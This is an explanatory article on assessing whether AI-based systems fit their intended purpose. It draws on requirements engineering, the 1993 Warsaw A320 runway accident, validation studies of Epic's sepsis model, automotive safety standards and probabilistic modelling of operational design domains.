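# Fitness-for-purpose assessment of AI-based systems: judging behaviour in the intended environment

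## What it means for a system to fit its purpose

Fitness-for-purpose assessment means finding out how well a system does what people use it for, in the conditions where they use it. Engineers assess this for any system, but it is harder when the system contains artificial intelligence (AI), because part of the system's behaviour comes from training data and no engineer wrote that part down.

Suppose a car has a camera and a program that finds pedestrians in the camera's images. The developers require the program to find 98 of every 100 pedestrians in a test set of labelled street images not used in training, and it does. Someone about to cross the road in front of the car wants to know whether it will stop in time on this street, at dusk, in the rain, if they walk out from behind a van. The test score is relevant, but whether the car stops also depends on its speed, brakes and tyres, the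 road surface and the pedestrian's movements, none of which the test measures.

### Verification and validation

Engineers call these checks verification and validation. Verification means checking that something meets its specification, which is a statement of what a system or component must do at its own inputs and outputs. Validation means checking that something serves its intended use. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" Both questions still appear in textbooks such as GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The developers of the pedestrian program have verified it against its target, but nobody has yet validated the car.

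People use "verification" and "validation" less consistently than this. In the same year, Boehm himself formally defined validation as a check at the end of development that software complies with its requirements, which sounds much like verification. A 1990 glossary from the engineering body IEEE defines validation as checking a system against "specified requirements", while the quality standard ISO 9000 ties it to a specific intended use. In machine learning, "validation data" usually means the data that developers use to tune a model during training, and the EU's AI Act adopts that sense. The car industry often combines the two terms as "V&V". *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* (Paardekooper and Borth, 2024) describes that whole process as one that ensures every component functions according to its specifications, a description under which a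 car could pass V&V without anyone asking Boehm's second question.

### Requirements, specifications and the assumptions between them

In their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained what connects the two checks. They separate the machine, which the developers build, from the environment, the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. Requirements belong to the environment. Zave later summarized the paper by writing that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

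Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. The customer wants the lift to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. This is a condition on the world that can be stated without mentioning a computer. The computer cannot control the lift car directly, but it can switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read a sensor at each floor. These are shared phenomena, meaning events and states that belong to both the machine and the environment, and a specification may refer only to these. Facts about lifts connect the motor switch to the lift's arrival. For example, if the motor runs with its direction set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds, and if the motor stops, the car halts after another 8 inches. Such statements are domain assumptions, which the developers take to be true of the environment whatever the machine does.

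The whole account fits in one line:

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means "entails". So if the environment is as W describes and the machine satisfies S, then R holds in the world. Jackson writes E, for the environment, instead of W, and *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of university lectures by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), uses D, for domain knowledge. Jackson insists that R must follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything else the argument needs to assume about the world must go into W, where critics can find and dispute it.

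We can apply the formula to the braking car, using invented round figures. The machine is the software that reads camera frames and issues brake commands. The camera, brakes, tyres, road and pedestrians count as environment because the software's developers take them as given.

- R: the car does not hit a pedestrian in its lane.
- S: whenever the frames show a pedestrian in the lane within 40 metres, the software commands full braking within 0.3 seconds and keeps braking until the car stands still.
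- W: the car travels at 50 km/h or less; nobody steps into the lane less than 25 metres ahead; the frames show every pedestrian who is in the lane within 40 metres; the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the command and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second.

Suppose a person steps out 25 metres ahead, the worst case that W allows. The frames show the person, the software commands braking within 0.3 seconds, and the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds later. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car travels 6.9 metres in that half-second. It then needs 13.8 metres to brake, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The car stops after about 21 metres, roughly 4 metres before the person, so R follows from W and S.

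If packed snow covers the road, the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second. The car needs 39 metres to stop and hits the person at about 33 km/h. If the road is dry but the person steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 40 km/h. If glare from a low sun washes out the image, the frames show nobody, so the condition in S is never met and the software satisfies S by doing nothing. In all three cases W is false and R fails even though the software satisfies S, so no amount of checking the software against S would have revealed the failure.

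A better detector would not help with the van, since the camera cannot see through it. In Jackson's similar lift example, a customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No program can do this, because ordinary lift equipment cannot detect who pressed which button. Somebody has to change the environment or give the machine more to sense and control. In the car, for example, the software could control speed as well. The same car stops in about 9 metres at 30 km/h, so if a rule made it slow to that speed beside parked vans, the argument would hold again for a person 12 metres away.

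### Where the assumptions come from, and how they fail

The false assumption can concern something that seems unrelated to the machine. Van Lamsweerde's running example in *From Worlds to Machines* is a controller that releases a car's handbrake automatically. Its designers reason that a driver who wants to leave presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, so the controller may release the brake when the engine speed rises. On a hot day, the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, and the controller releases the brake even though nobody wants to leave. The sensor reading was correct and the controller met its specification. W is hard to write because few people designing a handbrake would think to consider the air conditioning, and there is no obvious point at which the list of relevant facts is complete.

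Van Lamsweerde also separates assumptions by how firmly they hold. Some rest on natural laws, such as the relation between speed and braking distance. Some are hypotheses that are usually true, such as a dry road. Others are expectations about people, who may not oblige. Godfrey and colleagues show what to do with the weaker ones, using a traffic light that never shows green in both directions. The light prevents collisions only if drivers obey it, cars work and the power stays on. For each assumption the designer weighs how likely it is to fail, and at what cost, and then decides whether the system should guard against the failure. Where power cuts are rare, the designer may ignore them. Where they are common, the light needs a battery that flashes red in all directions. (Guarding against disobedient drivers would take something like steel walls that rise from the road on red, which the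 lecturers do suggest, though not very seriously.)

The same machine can therefore be fit for one place and unfit for another. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a door that opens with a password. It may work well in an office where people remember their passwords and keep them secret. In a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them, the same software lets in people it should keep out. Installing a machine can also change its surroundings, so Jackson wants W to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running. He says traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

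Easterbrook uses these distinctions to define verification and validation more precisely. Verification means checking that the program satisfies S, and that S and W together are enough for R. Validation means checking that the people who wrote the statements found all the relevant requirements, and that they found all the relevant properties of the environment. Testing the pedestrian program on labelled images is part of the first of these four checks, while fitness-for-purpose assessment takes in the other three.

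Assessors can easily neglect to ask whether requirements are missing. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies R perfectly, and one that brakes hard at every shadow very nearly does, but neither is useful for getting to work. A purpose usually needs several requirements that have to be traded off against each other, and a system serves it to some degree, so assessors ask both whether the system passes and how well it serves the purpose.

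### Who states the purpose

A system can be judged fit for its purpose only if somebody has said what it is for. In law, that is mostly the maker. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act defines a system's performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", which comes close to fitness for a purpose chosen by the provider.

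According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, the notion of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law and may largely decide which companies carry the AI Act's heaviest duties. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the definition unchanged but extended its use. A component now fulfils a "safety function" if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The amendment limits what a provider can gain by describing a product as, say, a convenience feature, because an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

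Medical device law works in a similar way. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's "intended purpose" by the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. In the US Food and Drug Administration's rule, 21 CFR 801.4, "intended uses" refers to the objective intent of those legally responsible for the device's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from their statements, the device's design or the circumstances in which they distribute it, so a carefully worded label does not by itself determine the intended use.

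The organisation that uses the system, which the AI Act calls the deployer, may have a different purpose from the maker's. A hospital may buy a program that was sold as a second reader of X-rays and let it read them alone. Under the Act, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The law also sets some limits regardless of what the maker or deployer wants. It requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. An assessor should therefore write down whose purpose is at issue, because a finding that the X-ray program is fit as a second reader is very little evidence that it is fit to read X-rays alone.

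### Systems with learned parts

An AI-based system combines conventional software, and often hardware, with one or more AI components. Lavazza and Morasca (2021) use nearly the same definition in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*. The AI component is rarely the whole product. According to the textbook chapter *From Models to Systems*, designers still have to decide whether the system acts on a prediction directly or only after ordinary code, another model or a person checks it, and this choice affects how well the system copes with mistakes.

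In the braking example, the condition "whenever the frames show a pedestrian" is hard to define. A programmer can write down exactly which sensor signal should stop the lift's motor, but nobody knows how to specify which of the countless possible grids of pixel values show a pedestrian. Even in plain language, it is unclear whether "pedestrian" includes a person on a scooter or a child on someone's shoulders. Developers therefore supply labelled examples and let the training find a rule that fits them. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that neither the literature nor the practice of AI makes clear what specification would let anyone judge such a component correct. He proposes that the measures developers already use to evaluate an AI form a major part of its specification.

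That is sensible, but R no longer follows when S is "finds 98 of every 100 pedestrians in the test set", because the missed pedestrians may be the ones who cross at dusk. An assessor can then only estimate how often R will hold. Van Lamsweerde warns that such arguments get much more complicated when requirements take the form "in at least X% of cases", and that engineers have little support for handling them.

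There is also a mismatch between how people describe an environment, in terms of road layouts, weather and other road users, and the arrays of numbers a neural network receives. Paardekooper and Borth call this a semantic gap, and McDermid (2024) cautions against relying too heavily on the human description because of it. Aviation has the same problem. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, reports that a certification framework built on requirement-driven development does not suit components developed from data, and that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is writing new guidelines for them.

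### What an assessment needs

The usual way to bound W for an automated system is to declare an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to operate, such as dry urban roads by day at up to 50 km/h. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, write that defining an ODD for a complex real-world system is extremely challenging and that the result is often incomplete.

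An assessment therefore needs a model of the environment, a model of the system and evidence for both. For the braking car, the first model would include how often the road is slippery, how often parked vans hide the kerb and how people step out from between them. The second would include how often the detector misses someone in each of those conditions, how long the brakes take to respond and what the car does after a late detection. Together, the models give an estimate of how often the car will fail to stop in time. Paardekooper and Borth, of the Dutch research institute TNO, use a similar method, which combines a probabilistic description of the ODD and a systematic list of the AI's possible failures with a model of the system. Every figure that matters to the result needs evidence. If the developers have measured the detector on 100,000 images but guessed the number of snowy days, the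 result may well depend mainly on the guess.

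## Why parts that meet their specifications can form an unfit system

The braking car's three collisions are imaginary. In 1993, a real airliner failed to brake in time for much the same reason.

### A false assumption about the world

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

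The A320 slows down on a runway with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels, and the reversers turn the engines' exhaust forwards. Both can be dangerous in the air, so the designers locked them until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the designers defined it using things that sensors can measure. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers opened only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning at a speed above 72 knots. The reversers opened only if both shock absorbers were compressed. In terms of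 W, S ⊢ R, the designers' W included the assumption that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both gears or spins the wheels of both.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, as the airline's manual allowed. The tower had reported a light wind from ahead and to the side, but a weather front was crossing the airport, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear followed nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock.

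Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the landing partly from the official data and partly from his own estimates as an aeronautical engineer. He calculates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes, leaving about 9 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, so even a landing with level wings would have delayed the braking by about four seconds. The condition on wheel speed was not met either, because the worn and lightly loaded tyres slid on a film of water about 3 millimetres deep instead of spinning up. The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable and listed no broken sensor or computer in its findings.

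In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin proposes that wherever a system's description mentions a fact about the world, engineers should add a separate variable for the sensed version of that fact. At Warsaw, "sensed touchdown" was false for nine seconds while the aircraft was on the runway.

The braking logic was only one of the causes. The commission treated the crew's decisions as the main cause, since they could still have abandoned the landing, and named the design and gaps in the operations manual as contributing causes. Leyman estimates that if the braking had started at once and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. It would have needed about 2,350 metres without the film of water, and about 2,225 metres at the highest speed and tailwind in the airline's manual.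 He concludes that it is "not profitable to try to isolate a single item".

He also estimated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots 15 extra knots, which left a margin of 8, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left a margin of 3 in gusty wind. So whether the assumption in the braking logic was safe depended on the speed allowance in another company's manual. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, cite a National Academies study that attributes only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems.

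### Different patients and a different question

The designers of the A320 could have written their assumption down, but with a trained model, much of W is implicit in the training data. The developers assume that new cases will resemble those in the data, and that the answer they trained the model to give is the one its users need.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals began using it. The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

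Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan independently tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that they reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

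Both results may well be right, because they answer different questions. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. This matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and a test that counts this as a successful prediction credits the model with what the doctor already suspected. Epic had also used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise definition and not one that means much to a hospital or a patient.

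The model's performance also depended on the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are hospitals that could benefit from its help. TechTarget describes a review of outside tests published up to August 2025 that found an average AUROC of 0.65.

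Epic released a second version in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own records, and the target is now a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. These changes address both of the old mismatches, and they helped. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 match or exceed the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for most sites. For comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

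| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC, yet its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many more cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The figures also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the model would help a hospital with patients who arrive already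 very ill. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Hazards without a fault

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. Low sun can wash out a camera image without any malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

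SOTIF analysis looks for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which together produce hazards. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's specification or performance. For example, the specification might omit what the car should do beside a row of parked vans, or the camera might not see clearly in glare. A triggering condition is a circumstance in traffic, such as a low sun straight ahead, that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. The camera's weakness would do no harm in a vehicle that only drives in tunnels. ISO 21448 also covers misuse that the maker could foresee.

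*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a part can pass the older kind of analysis and still be dangerous. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Malfunctions with a low combined rating are labelled QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality control is enough. The paper's example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings, using an AI component to decide whether the car is on such a road. Because the driver stays responsible throughout, the malfunction analysis rated unintended activation as QM. But if the component wrongly accepts a road, drivers let go of the wheel where they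 need to steer. A separate analysis of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) found that this could cause severe injuries and that drivers would not always manage to prevent them. The team, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, constructed the example and assumed that the remaining risk was too high, so it demonstrates a gap in the method but does not measure how often such errors happen.

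AI is only part of the difficulty. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the risk comes from the "open context", in which developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet. Hand-written software would have the same problem. Learned components add others, such as training data that leaves out part of the environment. A newer standard, ISO/PAS 8800, addresses these added problems but assumes that the safety of the whole vehicle has already been analysed. Nolte and colleagues criticise the standard for requiring a traceable link between that analysis and the AI component without explaining how to create one.

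### From "pedestrian" to pixels

Engineers can put low sun on a list of triggering conditions because they have a word for it. The semantic gap between human concepts and a neural network's numbers makes such a list hard to complete, because the network's weak spots may not correspond to any word.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask how anyone could specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and leave the question open. Kang and Shaw similarly argue that people would not need a generative AI model if they could specify the desired output precisely.

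Mathematicians can, however, specify closeness between images. A common robustness property takes an image x that the network f classifies correctly and requires the same answer for every image x′ that differs from it only slightly:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

For small networks, software can prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within ε of an image x. But this set of images has little relation to how pedestrians look in different conditions. Dusk changes nearly every pixel in an image of the same person in the same place by more than a small ε, so the proof does not cover dusk. An image of a distant person in dark clothes on wet asphalt may also lie within ε of an image of an empty road, and satisfying the property would then require a wrong answer.

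In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) would prefer properties about meaningful changes to an image, such as rotating or darkening it. Her examples show that even these properties depend on the network's purpose. A network that finds cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that inspects new cars in a factory should not.

Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding the gap by specifying the whole system. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and does not mention the learned component. This is good advice for writing requirements, but it helps less once the car is driving. The car measures distance with its own sensors, so the distance check leaves out any object that the perception network misses. Ladkin's distinction between touchdown and sensed touchdown also applies here.

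### Unreliable parts in a system that works

A system can also be fit even if one of its parts is unreliable. This matters for AI because, according to Sifakis (2026) in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rate that safety-critical systems must meet, which is around one failure per 100 million hours of operation.

The usual remedy is a guard, a simpler mechanism that can overrule the unreliable part. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which needs a simple sensor such as radar and a calculation based on how the car moves. Engineers can analyse it thoroughly if they restrict it to narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. If the driving software then misjudges an obstacle ahead, the emergency braking can still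 prevent a collision.

A guard such as emergency braking can trigger when it should not, and a car that brakes hard for nothing may get hit from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a layer between the main system and the guard. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency system would slam on the brakes at the last moment. A second AI model, built differently from the main one, could notice an unidentified obstruction earlier and have the car change lanes. Nobody can prove that this second model is reliable, but its job is only to make emergencies rarer.

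Layered protection works only if the layers do not fail together. Suppose the main system misses 2% of obstacles and the guard misses 1%. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same obstacle 2 times in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the obstacles appear in heavy spray. The guard misses a tenth of those and none of the others, while the main system misses 11% in spray and 1% elsewhere. Each system's overall miss rate is unchanged, but they now miss the same obstacle 11 times in 10,000, more than five times as often. Separate tests of the two systems would not reveal this. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the benefit of diverse layers is hard to demonstrate in any particular case.

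Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) turn this into a general position in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They observe that as AI makes up more of a system, people shift from asking for "safe use of AI" to asking for "safe AI", which they think is the wrong way round. Confidence in ordinary critical software comes from knowing how it works and how it fails. Nobody knows this about a large neural network, and testing covers only a small fraction of the situations it could meet, so they argue that engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. This is feasible for a system with a specific purpose because its builders can list the harms it could cause and work out how dependable each safeguard has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to look at the deployed system and its context instead of the model alone.

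The position is strongest for machines like cars, where a simple check can catch the worst outcomes. When nearly the whole system is AI, the checker usually has to be AI as well, as they concede, and then it is just as necessary to ask whether the checker can be trusted. Even a simple guard can fail. At Warsaw, the lock on the A320's spoilers was a guard made of conventional logic, and it kept the brakes from working because it was designed around a false assumption about the world. Moving the burden of proof to a guard still helps, since the assumptions behind two sensors are easier to examine than a network's millions of parameters, but somebody has to examine those assumptions.

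### Verification with an environment in it

Researchers in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a stated property, could object that the contrast so far is unfair to them. Their methods do not have to ignore the environment. Seshia and colleagues start from three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to verify. The verifier answers yes or no, and with a "no" it usually supplies a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the violation. Wing writes the task as

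E, M ⊨ P

which means that the system M, in the environment E, satisfies the property P. For a self-driving car, E would contain the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. This has the same shape as W, S ⊢ R. Where M is a trained model on its own, Wing replaces E with D, a description of the data that the model will meet, including data that nobody has seen yet.

The objection is correct that verification is not the same as testing parts in isolation. A proof about the whole car in a realistic E would be strong evidence about whether the car is fit. The difficulty is in specifying E and P. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. The traditional solution is to let E include more behaviour than is really possible, so that a proof errs on the safe side. For the braking car, this would mean letting pedestrians step out at any distance.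 The verifier would then return a counterexample in which someone appears one metre ahead, and no moving car could pass verification. If E instead assumes that nobody steps out closer than 25 metres, the proof succeeds, but the person behind the van is still in danger.

Wing acknowledges that the verifier has to assume the descriptions of E and P are correct. For D, she suggests checking the description with separate statistical methods, or starting with one small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Seshia and colleagues propose that the system monitor its own assumptions while it runs, so that it can react when one fails. At Warsaw, such a monitor would have needed a signal other than the shock absorbers and wheels. One possible signal was nose gear contact, which the flight recorder shows three seconds after the aircraft first touched the ground. Leyman notes that the later A330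 and A340 accept one main gear plus the nose gear as evidence of landing.

A yes-or-no answer is also a poor fit for systems that will sometimes fail whatever their makers do. Seshia and colleagues call for verification that returns a number, such as a probability. If verification did this, and there were evidence that the environment model E resembles the real streets, it would be hard to tell apart from fitness-for-purpose assessment. Most of the remaining work is finding that evidence.

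### Correctness and fitness

Kang and Shaw go further and suggest that software engineers should replace formal correctness as their goal with "fitness for intended purpose". A proof of correctness cannot show that the specification captures what the client wanted, and many useful systems never had a precise specification. Kang and Shaw would instead ask how good a system must be for each use, depending on how much harm a failure would do and how closely people supervise it. They would tolerate the error rates of generative AI where failures do little harm and a person checks every result. Formal proof is still worth the effort for unsupervised systems whose failures would be grave, so correctness remains the goal in that special case.

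A developer can easily claim that a system is "good enough" and can always adjust that standard after seeing the results. Kang and Shaw point out that the purpose itself may be bad. A model that reproduces biased human decisions does what its developers intended but is still unacceptable. Fitness is a more demanding goal than correctness only if someone sets the purpose and the acceptable failure rate in advance and lets others dispute them.

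Checking conformance to a specification still has several advantages over judging fitness for purpose. Two laboratories that run the same detector on the same labelled images should get the same score, whereas two teams that model the same streets probably will not get the same result. A proof can cover every possible input, which no amount of road testing can do, and Wing notes that companies such as Intel, Microsoft and Amazon use formal verification for this reason. A counterexample shows engineers where to start looking for the fault. The case for guards also depends on conformance, because a guard is only worth having if engineers can show that it meets its specification.

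Conformance also lets companies do business with each other. The firm that makes the pedestrian detector may supply ten carmakers and cannot take responsibility for their cars' brakes, tyres or speed. It can promise that the detector will find 98 of every 100 pedestrians in an agreed set of images. If a retrained version finds only 95, the carmaker can reject it the next day without modelling any streets.

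## Describing the intended environment in probabilities

A carmaker can reject the worse of two detectors without modelling any streets, but it has to model them to judge the whole car. It usually starts from a written operational design domain (ODD), such as "urban roads, daylight, light rain, up to 50 km/h". The ODD lists the conditions the car has to handle, but nobody can calculate a collision rate from it because it does not give how often it rains, or whether people step out from between parked vans more often in the rain.

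### Why the mix of conditions matters

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. If the developer had promised 90% for use in Germany, the first tester would pass the program and the second would fail it, though neither made a mistake. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy on random photos taken there would be 90.7%.

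A system's operational profile is the mix of uses and conditions it will meet in service. To get the accuracy in service, a tester multiplies the accuracy for each class by that class's share of the profile and adds the products. Either tester could therefore have corrected the result afterwards. The correction has limits, since the first tester's figure for dogs rests on only 100 photos, and weighting can't make up for a class missing from the test set.

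A system can perform well enough on average and still serve one group badly. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. Suppose it misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin, and both groups are equally large. The average is about one in 100 million, but people in the second group face 200 times the risk of those in the first. The requirement therefore has to hold for each group separately, and the tester needs to know the mix of conditions within each group.

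### Choosing variables and keeping them connected

To turn an ODD into a probability model, engineers first choose variables. Wiesbrock uses an ontology for this, which is a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. In his main example, automatic train operation, a track is regional or high-speed and consists of parts, each with a length, curvature and direction. A signal has a type, state and position along the track. He divides each property into classes such as "short" and "long", so that every situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes, and then gives each combination a probability.

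Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the environment into finer classes until the system fails about equally often everywhere within each class. "Light rain" is too coarse a class if the detector copes with drizzle at noon but not with drizzle lit by headlights. He concedes that engineers can hardly follow the rule systematically. They also can't be sure when they have finished, because of the semantic gap.

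Ten variables with five classes each give nearly ten million combinations. If the variables were independent, the engineers could estimate the class probabilities for each variable separately and multiply them. But suppose snow covers the road in 2% of driving hours and it is dark in 30% of them. Multiplying gives 0.6% for snow and darkness together. Snow falls in winter, when perhaps 60% of driving hours are dark, so the correct figure is 1.2%. A model that treats snow and darkness as independent would therefore estimate half the correct frequency for one of the most dangerous combinations.

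A Bayesian network can preserve these connections. It is a graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables it depends on. For a large ODD, these tables become too big to fill in by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers enter only the overall frequency of each class and a simple function for each dependence, such as how temperature depends on season, and an algorithm calculates the tables. He reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models worked significantly better than the common practice of testing combinations regardless of their frequency.

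### From recorded traffic to scenarios

TNO derives probabilities for road traffic from recordings of real traffic. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes TNO's StreetWise database, which uses data collected by cars with cameras, radar and satellite positioning. Onboard software turns the sensor signals into a list of objects, with the type, position and speed of each at every moment. Maps add the lanes and junctions, and weather archives add the rain and light conditions.

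Algorithms then tag activities in the recording, such as "decelerating" or "changing lane to the left", and search for combinations of tags. In a cut-in, for example, the recording car keeps its lane and another vehicle changes lane and ends up in front of it. TNO calls "cut-in" a scenario category and each recorded case a scenario. The database stores each scenario with its own parameters, such as the speeds of both vehicles and the gap between them. Scenarios can overlap, so a van that overtakes in a tunnel and then pulls in ahead belongs to several categories.

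Counting the scenarios in a category and dividing by the hours of driving gives the exposure, the expected number of encounters per hour. Engineers also need to know how the parameters vary. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, place a small bell-shaped curve over each recorded scenario and add the curves up:

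f(x) = (1 / Nhᵈ) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here x stands for the d parameters of a scenario, xᵢ for their values in the i-th of N recorded scenarios, K for the bell curve and h for its width. Because each cut-in contributes its speed and gap together, the estimated distribution will show if fast drivers tend to leave longer gaps. Fitting a separate curve to each parameter would lose that relationship.

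TNO uses the result to interpret a United Nations regulation under which an automated lane-keeping system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. De Gelder and Op den Camp call a scenario foreseeable if its parameters fall within a range set so that scenarios outside it occur less often than some chosen rate. Suppose a car meets five cut-ins per hour and the chosen rate is once in 10,000 hours. The range then has to include all but one in 50,000 cut-ins. If the engineers have recorded 3,000 cut-ins, they have probably never seen one outside the range, and their estimate of how often those occur depends heavily on the width they chose for the bell curves.

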